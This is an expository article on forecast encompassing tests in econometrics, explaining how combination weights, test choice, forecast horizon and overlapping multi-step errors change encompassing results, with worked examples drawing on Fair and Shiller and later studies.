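# Why forecast encompassing results change across horizons and samples

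## What a forecast encompassing test measures

Given two forecasts of the same quantity, forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 when no weighted average of the two has a smaller expected squared error than forecast 1 alone. Economists test for this when they compare forecasts of inflation, output growth or the chance of a recession. Chong and Hendry (1986), in *Econometric Evaluation of Linear Macro-Economic Models*, proposed such tests as a check on models too large for the usual specification tests. Clements and Harvey (2006), in *Forecast Encompassing Tests and Probability Forecasts*, point out that encompassing is formally the same as "conditional efficiency", which economists were already discussing in the early 1970s.

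Studies that repeat the test often find that a forecast encompasses a competing forecast at one horizon (the number of periods between making a forecast and the outcome it predicts) but not at another, or only in one span of years. A researcher can test each forecast against the other, so a pair has four possible results: only the first encompasses the second, only the second encompasses the first, each encompasses the other, or neither does. A changed result means a different one of these four.

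| | Test rejects "2 encompasses 1" | Test does not reject "2 encompasses 1" |
|---|---|---|
| **Test rejects "1 encompasses 2"** | Neither encompasses the other; each adds something | Forecast 2 encompasses forecast 1 |
| **Test does not reject "1 encompasses 2"** | Forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 | No verdict; the data cannot tell the forecasts apart |

A result moves to a neighbouring cell when only one of the two tests crosses its threshold. A full reversal, from "1 encompasses 2" to "2 encompasses 1", requires both tests to change, so it is much less likely to happen by chance. The top left cell is a common result. West (2000) notes in *Encompassing Tests When No Model Is Encompassing* that the literature on combining forecasts has repeatedly failed to find a single model that dominates all the others.

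Fair and Shiller (1988), in *The Informational Content of Ex Ante Forecasts*, give a good example of such a move. They regressed the actual growth of US real gross national product on pairs of forecasts of it, using 40 forecasts one quarter ahead and 37 forecasts four quarters ahead, from 1976 to 1986. The sources included Fair's own economic model and two commercial forecasting firms, DRI and WEFA. At one quarter, Fair's model and the firms' forecasts each contained information the other lacked, so neither encompassed the other. At four quarters, the model's forecasts still added information to the firms', but the firms' forecasts no longer added significantly to the model's. The comparison of DRI with WEFA fell in the "no verdict" cell because their forecasts were too alike for the regression to separate. In an earlier paper, *Econometric Modeling as Information Aggregation* (1987), Fair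 and Shiller found a change in the opposite direction. A vector autoregression, a statistical model that predicts several variables from their own past values, added information to Fair's model at four quarters but none at one.

At four quarters, though, the firms' forecasts still received weights of about a third, a large weight to treat as zero. Judging whether the firms' information had faded or 37 observations were too few to measure it requires understanding how the weight and its test work.

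### The combination weight

Write y for the outcome and f1 and f2 for the two forecasts. A forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast, so e1 = y − f1 and e2 = y − f2, and a positive error means that the forecast was too low. The combined forecast puts a weight λ on forecast 2 and the rest on forecast 1:

fc = (1 − λ)f1 + λf2

Its error is (1 − λ)e1 + λe2, which rearranges to

ec = e1 − λ(e1 − e2).

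The outcome cancels out of the difference e1 − e2, leaving f2 − f1. This forecast difference, Δ, is therefore known in advance: it is the amount by which forecast 2 stands above forecast 1. Squaring ec and taking long-run averages, written E[·], gives

E[ec²] = E[e1²] − 2λE[e1Δ] + λ²E[Δ²].

As a function of λ this is a parabola, and its lowest point lies at

λ = E[e1Δ] / E[Δ²] = (E[e1²] − E[e1e2]) / (E[e1²] + E[e2²] − 2E[e1e2]).

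*Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) gives the right-hand expression as the optimal weight. It equals zero exactly when E[e1Δ] does, which means that the errors of forecast 1 are orthogonal to the difference between the two forecasts. Suppose forecast 1 puts growth at 2% and forecast 2 at 3%. If growth on such occasions tends to exceed 2%, forecast 2 contains information that forecast 1 lacks, and λ is positive.

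The less accurate of two forecasts can still improve a combination. Suppose, for example, that both forecasts' errors average zero, with variances of 1 for forecast 1 and 1.5 for forecast 2, and a covariance of 0.9. Then λ = (1 − 0.9) / (1 + 1.5 − 1.8) = 0.1/0.7, or about 0.14. The best combination gives forecast 2 a seventh of the weight, even though its expected squared error is 50% larger, because its errors are partly different from those of forecast 1. The gain is small, with expected squared error falling from 1 to 0.986.

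In this example, forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 only if the covariance of their errors is exactly 1, the variance of forecast 1's error. That requires a correlation of 0.82 between the errors instead of 0.73. If the covariance were 1.1, λ would be −0.33, and the best combination would subtract some of forecast 2. The result therefore depends on the correlation between the errors as well as the accuracy of each forecast, and a modest change in that correlation can move λ from positive through zero to negative.

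### From the weight to a test

The error equation above is already a regression. Moving terms across, as Pitarakis (2023), in *Direct Multi-Step Forecast based Comparison of Nested Models via an Encompassing Test*, does, gives

e1 = λ(e1 − e2) + ec.

A researcher with T past forecasts and their outcomes can regress e1 on e1 − e2 and test whether the slope is zero. The other route leaves the slope aside. It takes the encompassing differential, the series

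d = e1(e1 − e2),

with one value for each forecast date. The mean of d is E[e1Δ], the numerator of λ, so it is zero when forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 and positive when forecast 2 deserves a positive weight. The test statistic is the sample mean of d divided by its standard error, an estimate of how far the sample mean typically strays from the true one. If the values of d are independent of one another, the standard error is the standard deviation of d divided by the square root of T. Forecasts made several periods ahead have serially correlated errors, which calls for a different formula.

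The null hypothesis, which a researcher provisionally assumes and tries to reject, is that the mean of d is zero. The p-value is the probability, if the null is true, of a statistic at least as extreme as the one observed. By convention, researchers reject the null when the p-value is below 5%. Size is how often the test rejects a true null, and power is how often it rejects a false one. Size should equal the chosen 5%, but it can be much larger if the test's standard error is too small, and the output won't show the problem.

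Most encompassing tests are one-sided: they reject only when the mean of d is well above zero. Harvey and colleagues justify this by assuming that the combination weight is not negative. A one-sided test therefore cannot detect a rival forecast that deserves a negative weight. Fair and Shiller found examples in the DRI and WEFA forecasts for one quarter ahead. These had significantly negative weights alongside a survey of forecasters by the American Statistical Association and the National Bureau of Economic Research, which collected its answers later in the quarter. They suggested that perhaps only a third of the people in the survey used the newest data. The survey would then equal the commercial forecast plus a third of the revision that the new data called for. The best forecast would be three times the survey minus twice the commercial forecast, so the commercial forecast would be useful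 as a correction to the survey.

The significance threshold also depends on whether the test is one-sided or two-sided. Fair and Shiller's t-statistics (estimates divided by their standard errors) at four quarters were 1.64 for DRI and 1.75 for WEFA against Fair's model. With 37 observations and three coefficients, the 5% threshold is about 2.03 for a two-sided test and 1.69 for a one-sided test. DRI's t-statistic is below both thresholds, but WEFA's is high enough to pass the one-sided test, so the finding that Fair's model encompassed WEFA's forecasts at that horizon depends partly on which test is used.

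Power matters even more. Suppose a researcher has 40 one-period-ahead forecasts from the earlier example with λ = 0.14, and the errors are independent and normally distributed. The null that forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 is false, but the test rejects it in only about one sample in six. It rejects the opposite null, that forecast 2 encompasses forecast 1, in more than nine samples out of ten. Although the true λ is the same in every sample, most researchers would therefore report that forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2, and a minority would report that neither encompasses the other.

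For this reason a failure to reject is weak evidence that λ is zero, though applied work often treats it as stronger. *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* (2026) puts recession probabilities from a proposed model and a benchmark into one regression for yes-or-no outcomes. In most cases the benchmark's coefficient is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the paper concludes that "benchmark forecasts contribute no incremental information". That may be true, but the coefficient's confidence interval would be a better guide than the test result.

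The test can use either the regression slope or the mean of d, and the two versions are interchangeable in large samples with normal errors. Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold (1998), in *Tests for Forecast Encompassing*, moved away from the regression because its test statistic no longer follows the expected distribution when forecast errors are not normal. The standard error causes this problem. Clark and McCracken (1999), in *Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy and Encompassing for Nested Models*, write out both statistics, and both have the mean of d in the numerator. In the denominator, the regression version uses the average of e1² multiplied by the average of Δ², while the mean-of-d version uses the sample variance of d.

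The two denominators agree if the size of e1 is unrelated to the size of Δ. But economic forecast errors often have fat tails, and e1 and Δ both tend to be large in a bad quarter. The regression formula does not account for this, so its standard error is too small. For example, if e1 and Δ follow a joint Student's t distribution with six degrees of freedom, the true variance is twice what the regression formula implies. A one-sided test at a nominal 5% level then rejects a true null about 12% of the time, however long the sample. A single recession in the evaluation period can have a similar effect, causing a rejection that disappears when the sample starts a few years later.

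### Other regressions under the same name

The weights in the derivation sum to one, a scheme that goes back to Bates and Granger's 1969 work on combining forecasts. Two other regressions are also called encompassing tests. Chong and Hendry's regresses the error of forecast 1 on forecast 2, which amounts to fixing the weight on forecast 1 at one. Fair and Shiller's, from *Comparing Information in Forecasts from Econometric Models* (1990), regresses the outcome on both forecasts, and in its full form it has free weights and an intercept. Fair and Shiller argued for free weights because both weights should be zero if both forecasts are pure noise, which is impossible if the weights must sum to one. They kept the intercept because without it two useless forecasts would still get non-zero weights whenever the outcome has a non-zero average.

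These regressions have different null hypotheses, and a simple example shows how much they can differ. Suppose growth equals some indicator x plus unpredictable noise. Forecast 1 is 2x, which uses the right indicator but doubles its effect. Forecast 2 is x plus irrelevant noise with the same variance as x. Halving forecast 1 gives x exactly, so forecast 2 adds no useful information.

| Regression | Restriction on the weights | Weight on forecast 2 in this case |
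|---|---|---|
| e1 on a constant and e1 − e2 (Harvey and colleagues) | Sum to one | 0.5 |
| e1 on a constant and f2 (Chong and Hendry) | Forecast 1 has weight one | −0.5 |
| y on a constant, f1 and f2 (Fair and Shiller) | None | 0 |

When the weights must sum to one, forecast 2 gets half the weight only because averaging shrinks forecast 1, which is exaggerated. An unrestricted regression halves forecast 1 directly and gives forecast 2 zero weight. The Chong and Hendry regression gives forecast 2 a negative weight, which a one-sided test would not detect.

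Clements and Harvey derived the population condition for a zero weight in each regression and found that the three conditions can disagree even for ordinary forecasts, although researchers often assume otherwise. The conditions coincide when forecast 1 is uncorrelated with its own error, meaning that no rescaling would improve it. Forecasts from a well-fitted model have this property, at least on the data used to fit it, but judgmental forecasts may not. In Clements and Harvey's simulations of recession probabilities, forecasts that did not come from a fitted model and left out a relevant variable gave the same pattern of signs as the table. The weight was positive when the weights summed to one, negative in the Chong and Hendry regression, and zero when the weights were free.

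They prefer the free-weight regression, which usually had the most power for model-based forecasts in their simulations. But the restricted version has a single parameter with a clear meaning, and in some of their cases it had more power. Two studies of the same pair of forecasts can reach different results because they ran different regressions. λ will also change if a forecaster overreacts in one period and not in another, even if the rival's information is the same throughout.

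The choice of regression does not matter in tidy data. The Economics Network's *Forecast encompassing tests as a means of forecast comparison* is a teaching exercise that uses 112 quarters of artificial data. In it, the Fair and Shiller regression and the Chong and Hendry regression run in both directions lead to the same conclusion, that the second forecast encompasses the first.

### Equal accuracy and the Diebold–Mariano test

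The most common test in forecast comparison, proposed by Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano in 1995, has a different null hypothesis, that the two forecasts are equally accurate. For squared errors, it divides the sample mean of e1² − e2² by a standard error and compares the result with a normal or Student's t distribution. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. The encompassing test applies the same procedure to d instead of e1² − e2². Harvey develops both tests in the thesis *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts* (1997) and calls them tests of "companion null hypotheses".

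A little algebra shows how close the companionship is. Since e2 = e1 − Δ,

e1² − e2² = 2e1Δ − Δ² = 2d − Δ²,

and the mean of this series is (2λ − 1)E[Δ²]. Equal accuracy therefore means λ = ½. Forecast 1 encompassing forecast 2 means λ = 0, and forecast 2 encompassing forecast 1 means λ = 1. Two forecasts that are equally accurate can never encompass each other unless they are identical; the best thing to do with them is to average them. In the worked example the mean of e1² − e2² is −0.5, so forecast 1 is clearly the more accurate, yet λ is 0.14 and it does not encompass forecast 2. A researcher who finds a significant difference in accuracy has learned which side of one half λ lies on and no more than that.

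The reverse also happens. Fair and Shiller remark that the survey forecasts' dominance at one quarter was not obvious from root mean squared errors, the usual summary of accuracy, and became clear only in the regression. *Forecasting: theory and practice*, a survey of the field, says that encompassing tests need a few more assumptions than tests of equal accuracy but might be preferable in certain contexts (*Forecasting* (2020)).

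Because the two tests share the same arithmetic, evidence about one is useful for the other. When the standard error is unreliable for one test, it tends to be unreliable for both, mainly because of the sample length and the serial correlation of the errors. In their 2017 simulations, Harvey and colleagues counted how often the usual variance estimate came out negative, which makes the statistic impossible to compute. The frequencies for the two tests were very close at each combination of sample size, horizon and serial correlation. Evidence about power does not carry over in the same way, since λ can be far from one half when it is close to zero.

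Both tests take the forecasts as given. In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2015) complains that much of the literature uses his test to compare models, which it was never meant to do. Encompassing tests have the same problem when the forecasts come from estimated models, and it is most serious when one model contains the other.

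## How the true combination weight depends on the horizon

A forecaster who predicts growth one, two and four quarters ahead makes three forecasts, each with its own errors. λ depends on those errors, so it can differ at every horizon. λ(h) denotes its value h periods ahead. If λ(1) is well above zero and λ(4) is zero, forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2 at four quarters but not at one, so a researcher can find different results at the two horizons even without sampling error.

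### Two forecasters who see different things

Suppose the outcome is the sum of two independent components, a and b, each with mean zero and variance 1. From one period to the next, a keeps 90% of its value on average and b keeps 50%, so their persistences are 0.9 and 0.5. In an economy, a might be the business cycle and b the effect of strikes and cold winters. Forecaster 1 observes only a, and forecaster 2 observes only b. (To keep the arithmetic simple, neither looks at past outcomes, which would reveal the other component.) Their best forecasts h periods ahead are

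f1 = 0.9^h × a and f2 = 0.5^h × b.

The error of forecast 1 has two parts: the future changes in a that nobody can predict, and the entire future value of b. This error is uncorrelated with f1. Its covariance with f2 is 0.5^(2h), the variance of f2, because the future value of b equals f2 plus something unpredictable. The numerator of λ, E[e1Δ], is therefore 0.5^(2h). The two forecasts are independent, so the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, and

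λ(h) = 0.5^(2h) / (0.5^(2h) + 0.9^(2h)).

| Horizon h | λ(h) | Cut in forecast 1's expected squared error from the best combination | Outcome variance explained by forecast 1 | Outcome variance explained by forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 5% | 40.5% | 12.5% |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.4% | 32.8% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.002% | 21.5% | 0.2% |

Each extra period multiplies the ratio of forecast 2's weight to forecast 1's by (0.5/0.9)², or about 0.31. Both forecasters know less at longer horizons, but forecaster 2's knowledge declines faster. If the labels were swapped, λ would rise from 0.76 at one period to 0.99 at four. The vector autoregression that added information to Fair's model at four quarters but not at one may have had a longer-lasting advantage of this kind.

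λ(4) is still positive, so strictly speaking forecast 1 doesn't encompass forecast 2 at horizon 4, but the gain from combining them is far too small to detect or use. The weight can also be exactly zero. If forecaster 2 knew only about events that affect just the next quarter, forecaster 2's best forecast for any later quarter would be the long-run mean, and forecast 1 would encompass it.

### The same forecasts with free weights

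In the regression with free weights, both coefficients are 1 at every horizon, because the outcome h periods ahead is f1 + f2 plus noise, where f1 = 0.9^h × a and f2 = 0.5^h × b. Neither forecast ever encompasses the other, even though forecast 2's share of the outcome's variance falls from 12.5% to 0.2%. The free weight on forecast 2 measures how far to move the prediction when forecast 2 moves by one unit, and it does not depend on how much forecast 2 varies, which at four periods is very little. By contrast, λ(h) does reflect that variation in this example, because it equals forecast 2's share of the variance that the two forecasts explain together.

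In central bank forecasts, too, the coefficient can change little with the horizon while explanatory power falls sharply. Conrad, Enders and Müller (2025), in *Inflation Forecast Targeting Revisited*, regressed euro-area inflation on a constant and the European Central Bank's projections of it. For 2001 to 2021, the estimated coefficient on the projection was 1.04 at one quarter and 0.90 at four, but the share of the variance of inflation that the projections explained fell from 86% to 11%.

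Free weights stay at 1 only if the forecasters scale their forecasts perfectly and have no information in common. Real forecasts also contain noise. A central bank's projection, for example, combines several models, technical assumptions about oil prices and interest rates, and staff judgment. Conrad and colleagues show that noise of constant size pulls the coefficient towards zero as the horizon grows, because the informative part of the forecast shrinks. If forecast 2 in the example had independent noise with a variance of 0.05, its free weight would be 0.83 at one period, 0.56 at two and 0.07 at four.

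So free weights can also shrink as the horizon lengthens, and the weights of about a third that Fair and Shiller found for the commercial firms at four quarters could be an example. But those weights had standard errors of about 0.2, so the data are compatible with true weights anywhere from zero to about 0.7.

### Forecasts converge on the long-run mean

A longer horizon also reduces the forecast difference, Δ, even where it leaves λ unchanged. If both components in the example have a persistence of 0.7, the two forecasters are equally good at every horizon and λ is always 0.5. But each forecast is its component multiplied by 0.7^h, so both approach zero, the long-run mean, as h grows. The variance of Δ falls from 0.98 at one period to 0.48 at two and 0.115 at four. Averaging the forecasts gives a lower expected squared error than using either one alone, by 16% at one period but only 1.5%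 at four. With the same number of forecasts, a test will therefore reject encompassing less often at four periods than at one, although the true weight is the same.

In the 2001–2021 data, the ECB's inflation projections varied less as the horizon lengthened, and by eight quarters they had settled close to the bank's target. Inflation had a standard deviation of 0.96 percentage points, while the projections had standard deviations of 0.86 at one quarter, 0.35 at four and 0.20 at eight. When two institutions both forecast about 1.8% for a date two years away, a researcher has very little to compare.

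At such horizons λ can depend on the forecasters' beliefs about the long-run average rather than on the information they have. Suppose each forecasts the long-run average, but forecaster 1 believes it is 2.0% and forecaster 2 believes it is 2.4%. Then Δ is always 0.4, and λ is the distance from 2.0 to the true average divided by 0.4. If the true average is 2.3%, λ is 0.75. Forecast 2 gets most of the weight because its estimate of the average is closer, however accurate or inaccurate it is one quarter ahead.

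Economists often forecast at horizons where their models have little or no predictive power. Galbraith and Tkacz (2007), in *How Far Can Forecasting Models Forecast?*, estimated the "content horizon" of US and Canadian economic series, beyond which a forecast has no smaller expected squared error than the series' mean. They then checked the horizons used in about eighty published forecasting studies. For GDP and industrial production, which their own models could hardly predict beyond the shortest horizons, the typical study forecast beyond the content horizon. Weather forecasters, by contrast, usually don't issue daily temperature forecasts more than about seven days ahead.

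The derivation above favours estimating a separate weight for each horizon, but there may not be enough data to do so. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) combined several models' weekly forecasts for the United States, with weights that were either separate for each horizon or shared across horizons. Separate weights were slightly better one to two weeks ahead and slightly worse three to four weeks ahead. One likely reason is that sharing provides more data for estimating the weights. Consistent with this, the disadvantage of separate weights at long horizons shrank as the training period grew.

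### The value in quarter h or the total up to quarter h

"Four quarters ahead" can mean growth in the fourth quarter from now or growth over all four quarters together, and the two have different combination weights. In the example with persistences of 0.9 and 0.5, the best forecast of the total over h periods multiplies a by 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^h and b by the same sum with 0.5 in place of 0.9. The weight on forecast 2 is the second sum squared, divided by the total of both squared sums.

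| Horizon h | λ for the value in period h | λ for the total over periods 1 to h |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.009 | 0.08 |
| 8 | 0.0001 | 0.04 |

The total over the h periods includes the early ones, in which forecaster 2 still knows something useful, so the weight falls much more slowly. The average over those periods has the same λ as the total, because averaging only divides the outcome and both forecasts by h. Fair and Shiller's four-quarter regressions explain growth over all four quarters, so they should reflect some of a forecaster's knowledge about the first quarter.

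One forecaster's advantage is often limited to the current quarter, because it comes from having newer data or reading monthly indicators better. Suppose growth is uncorrelated from one quarter to the next, and forecaster 2 knows growth in the first quarter while forecaster 1 knows only the average growth rate. Forecaster 2 then has no advantage in forecasting growth in the fourth quarter alone. For total growth over four quarters, forecaster 2 can explain a quarter of the variance, and over eight quarters only an eighth, because the first quarter is a smaller part of the total.

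If growth is persistent, the newest figure also helps predict later quarters, but less with each quarter ahead. At a persistence of 0.5, it explains 25% of the variance of growth one quarter ahead and 0.4% four quarters ahead. When forecaster 2 knows everything forecaster 1 knows and has one more observation, λ stays at 1 at every horizon, and only Δ shrinks. For λ to fall as the horizon grows, forecaster 1 must have an advantage that fades more slowly, such as a better model of the business cycle.

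Inflation statistics mix the two kinds of target. The year-on-year rate is roughly the sum of four quarterly rates, so a forecast of it for two quarters ahead covers the last published quarter, the current quarter and the next two. *The trouble with predictions* (2018), a Bundesbank research brief, points out that a forecaster could use the average quarterly rate for the three unknown quarters and still beat a forecast of the average year-on-year rate, because one quarter is already published. If year-on-year forecasts stop being useful after three quarters, the quarterly forecasts inside them are probably useful only for the current quarter. Rival forecasters know the same published figures, so these cancel out of Δ. While the target still includes published quarters, comparing year-on-year forecasts amounts to comparing forecasts of the total for the unknown quarters.

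The choice of target can change measured predictability a great deal. Galbraith and Tkacz found that monthly inflation was less predictable than twelve-month inflation at every horizon. Isiklar and Lahiri (2006) found that survey forecasts of annual GDP growth in 18 developed countries had some value up to about 18 months ahead, far longer than is usual for quarterly growth. Two studies of the same forecasters can therefore report different encompassing results "at four quarters" just because one used quarterly rates and the other annual ones.

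### How far ahead survey forecasts remain informative

Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, used an encompassing test to find the horizon at which forecasts stop being informative. In their test forecast 1 is the mean of the outcome over the evaluation sample, and forecast 2 is the forecast under study. The regression is

y − mean = λ(h)(f2 − mean) + error,

which is the error regression from the previous section with the mean as forecast 1. In practice they regress the outcome on a constant and the forecast, and test whether the slope is positive, with a standard error that allows for serial correlation. They start at the shortest horizon and move outwards until the test first fails to reject. The last horizon with a rejection is the estimated limit. A companion test in the style of Diebold and Mariano compares the forecast's mean squared error with the variance of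 the outcome.

In one simulation design, forecasts were informative only one period ahead. The encompassing test found this limit in 59% of samples with 50 forecasts and 79% of samples with 100. In another design, based on US GDP growth, the outcome had a persistence of 0.42, so forecasts were slightly informative at every horizon. The test put the limit at one quarter in about two thirds of samples, whether they had 50 or 100 forecasts. The estimated limit is therefore the horizon at which information becomes too weak to detect in a sample of that size, and it will often be too short. The companion test erred in the opposite direction in the first design, where it rejected a true null about 12% of the time instead of 5% with 50 forecasts.

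The data were the average forecasts from Consensus Economics, which surveys professional forecasters, for the United States, the euro area, Japan, Germany, the United Kingdom, Italy, Canada and France. They ran from 1996 to 2016, with up to 79 forecasts at each horizon from the current quarter to six quarters ahead.

| Outcome | Median limit, encompassing test | Range across economies | Median limit, companion test |
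|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly GDP growth | 2 quarters | 1 to 5 | 1.5 quarters |
| Year-on-year consumer price inflation | 3 quarters | 3 to 4 | 3 quarters |
| Quarterly growth of private consumption | 3 quarters | 0 to 5 | 0.5 quarters |
| Quarterly change in the three-month interest rate | 2 quarters | 0 to 6 | 2 quarters |

The inflation limit is less impressive than it looks because year-on-year rates include quarters that forecasters already know. The gap between the tests for private consumption probably comes from biased forecasts. The encompassing regression has an intercept that absorbs constant bias, so a forecast that is always half a point too high can still pass. The companion test uses the forecast without this adjustment. Italian GDP forecasts were informative for five quarters by one test and for one quarter by the other.

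Governments announce large changes in value-added tax long before they happen, so some information about distant inflation is public early. Breitung and Knüppel had shortened the Japanese and British samples to leave out these changes. With those periods included, Japanese inflation forecasts were informative for at least six quarters. A forecaster who properly accounted for an announced tax rise would deserve a large weight at long horizons in that sample, but might deserve none in a sample without a tax rise.

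The published version, Breitung and Knüppel (2021), adds tests against a mean that is recalculated as new data arrive, and concludes that the survey forecasts are "barely informative beyond two to four quarters ahead". Conrad and colleagues applied the tests to the ECB's projections and found a limit of three quarters, whether or not they included the inflation surge after 2021. Their preferred null hypothesis was that the projection's weight is at most one half, meaning it is no more accurate than the mean. In the data up to 2021, they could not reject that null for the four-quarter projection (p = 0.23), but they did reject a weight of zero (p = 0.04). The four-quarter projection therefore still added something to the mean, although the tests did not show that it was more accurate.

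## Why multi-step forecast errors overlap, and what the overlap costs

Two forecasts of growth over the next four quarters, made one quarter apart, cover three of the same quarters. If a recession begins in one of those three, both forecasts will probably be too high. Their errors are therefore correlated, and 40 such forecasts contain less information than 40 with uncorrelated errors. This overlap grows with the horizon, so a test that ignores it can be reliable for one-quarter forecasts but misleading for four-quarter forecasts.

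### Why the errors are correlated up to lag h − 1

Suppose the outcome follows a first-order autoregression, in which each value is a fraction φ of the previous one plus an unpredictable shock ε:

y(t+1) = φy(t) + ε(t+1).

The best forecast of y three periods ahead is φ³y(t). Substituting the equation into itself twice, as Pitarakis does, gives the error of the forecast made at date t:

e(t) = ε(t+3) + φε(t+2) + φ²ε(t+1).

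The forecast made one period later has the error

e(t+1) = ε(t+4) + φε(t+3) + φ²ε(t+2).

Both errors contain ε(t+3) and ε(t+2). The shocks are independent, so only these two contribute to the covariance between the errors. In units of the common shock variance, the covariance is φ + φ³, and each error has a variance of 1 + φ² + φ⁴. The error of the forecast made two periods after the original shares only ε(t+3) with the original error, which gives a covariance of φ². The error of the forecast made three periods after the original shares no shocks with it.

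| φ | Correlation of three-step errors one period apart | Two periods apart | Three or more periods apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

When φ is 0, the outcome is pure noise around its average. The three-step error is then just ε(t+3), which no other three-step error contains, so the errors are uncorrelated even though the forecast periods overlap.

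The error of an optimal forecast h periods ahead is a sum of the h shocks that arrive after the forecast date. Two errors k periods apart share h − k of these shocks, so they can be correlated up to lag h − 1 but not beyond. Clark and McCracken (2005), in *Evaluating Direct Multi-Step Forecasts*, build this pattern into their theory and note that even well-specified models produce it.

Forecast errors overlap more when the target is a total over several periods than when it is a single value. If y is pure noise and the target is its total over h periods, the error is the sum of h shocks, and errors k periods apart have a correlation of (h − k)/h. Over four quarters, the correlations are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. If y instead follows an AR(1) process with φ = 0.5, they are 0.75, 0.46 and 0.19. For a series with little persistence, such as share returns, errors in forecasting the fourth period's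 value are nearly uncorrelated, while errors in forecasting the four-period total are strongly correlated. Fair and Shiller's 37 forecasts of four-quarter growth cover only ten non-overlapping years.

### The effect on the mean of d

The standard error in an encompassing test depends on the serial correlation of d = e1Δ. If r1 is the correlation between neighbouring values of d, r2 the correlation between values two periods apart, and so on, the variance of the sample mean is approximately

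(variance of d / T) × (1 + 2r1 + 2r2 + … + 2r(h−1)).

The naive standard error treats the values of d as independent, which sets the last bracket to 1. Multiplying the variance of d by the correct value of the bracket gives the long-run variance. Dividing T by the same value gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent observations that would give the same precision.

If e1 and Δ are independent, the autocorrelation of d at each lag is the autocorrelation of e1 multiplied by that of Δ. (A constant Δ counts as having an autocorrelation of 1.) Real forecast differences respond to the same news that caused earlier errors, so they are not independent of those errors. With normally distributed variables, however, this product rule still holds under the null if forecast 1's errors are unrelated to everything that was known when it was made.

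Suppose a researcher has 40 quarterly forecasts of growth over four quarters, with error correlations of 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The forecast difference has a persistence of 0.9, which means autocorrelations of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729. The autocorrelations of d are then

- 0.75 × 0.9 = 0.675 at lag 1,
- 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.405 at lag 2,
- 0.25 × 0.729 = 0.182 at lag 3.

The autocorrelations add up to 1.262, so the variance of the mean is 1 + 2 × 1.262 = 3.52 times the naive one, and the 40 forecasts carry about as much information about the mean as 11 independent ones. An exact formula for 40 observations gives 3.42, which changes little. The naive standard error is too small by a factor of √3.52, or 1.88, so a naive t-statistic of 2.5 becomes 1.33, and its one-sided p-value rises from 0.6% to about 9%.

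If Δ is serially uncorrelated, every product is zero and the overlap costs nothing, although the errors are just as correlated as before.

| Persistence of Δ | Variance of the mean, relative to the naive one | Effective sample size (T = 40) | Corrected value of a naive t of 2.5 | How often a naive one-sided 5% test rejects a true null |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 2.5 | 5% |
| 0.5 | 2.06 | 19 | 1.74 | 13% |
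| 0.9 | 3.52 | 11 | 1.33 | 19% |
| 1 | 4 | 10 | 1.25 | 21% |

Δ is highly persistent when two forecasters disagree about the long-run growth rate or when one relies on a slow-moving indicator, but it has little persistence when they disagree because of last-minute data or random judgment. As the horizon lengthens, each forecast approaches its forecaster's estimate of the long-run mean. Disagreement about that mean can then become the main part of Δ, so the problem may be worst at the longest horizons.

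The horizon also matters because forecast errors share more shocks at longer horizons. With a persistence of 0.9 in Δ, the variance of the mean is 1.9 times the naive variance for totals over two quarters, 3.5 times for four and 6.2 times for eight, so a naive 5% test rejects a true null about 12% of the time at two quarters, 19% at four and 25% at eight. A researcher who ignores the overlap will more often find that forecast 2 adds information at long horizons, and may mistake this for a real rise in λ. Correcting the standard error removes the excess false rejections, but at eight quarters the test has only six or seven effective observations with which to detect a real contribution.

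### When the correlation runs beyond lag h − 1

The cut-off at lag h − 1 applies to forecasts that use all the available information, and most real forecasts don't. Forecaster 1 in the earlier example sees only component a, so the one-period error includes all of next period's b. Because b has a persistence of 0.5, the correlation between one-period errors is 0.42 for errors one period apart and 0.21 for errors two periods apart, even though the forecasts don't overlap.

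This can also happen when the null is true. Suppose both forecasters see a and miss b, and forecaster 2 adds an irrelevant judgment to the forecast, so forecast 1 encompasses forecast 2. If the judgment has a persistence of 0.9, the variance of the mean of d is 2.4 times the naive estimate, and a t-statistic of 2.5 based on the naive estimate should be 1.6. A researcher who applies the h − 1 rule to these one-period forecasts would make no correction.

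Misspecified models also produce correlated errors. A model that misses a slow rise in trend productivity growth will underpredict growth for years, so its errors will stay positive. Rolling estimation, in which a researcher re-estimates a model each period from the latest R observations, adds correlation because neighbouring estimates use nearly the same data. An unusual quarter that distorts the coefficients will affect forecasts for the ten years it stays in a 40-quarter window.

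Volatility clustering, the tendency of large errors to follow large errors, does not extend the correlation of d when forecast 1 is optimal. The old error is known after h periods, and the new one averages zero whatever the old one was. If forecast 2 should get a positive weight, however, the average of d rises and falls with the size of Δ, and d can stay correlated for as long as a volatile period lasts. This extra correlation mainly affects the power of the test.

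Including autocorrelations up to lag h − 1 is therefore the minimum correction, though estimating them at longer lags from a short sample causes other problems.

### Keeping every forecast or one in h

A researcher with overlapping forecasts can keep all of them and correct the standard error. Lars Hansen and Robert Hodrick proposed such a correction in 1980, in work on forward exchange rates. The correction leaves the estimated weight unchanged and adds the first h − 1 autocovariances to the variance. Alternatively, the researcher can keep only every h-th forecast, so that no two cover the same period. If the forecasts are otherwise optimal, the remaining errors are uncorrelated and the naive standard error is correct.

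Dropping overlapping forecasts often discards very little information. In the example with 40 four-quarter-ahead forecasts, keeping every fourth one leaves 10. Keeping all 40 gives as much information as 10 independent observations when Δ is constant, and 11 when Δ has a persistence of 0.9. The number rises to 19 when the persistence is 0.5, and to 40 when Δ is uncorrelated.

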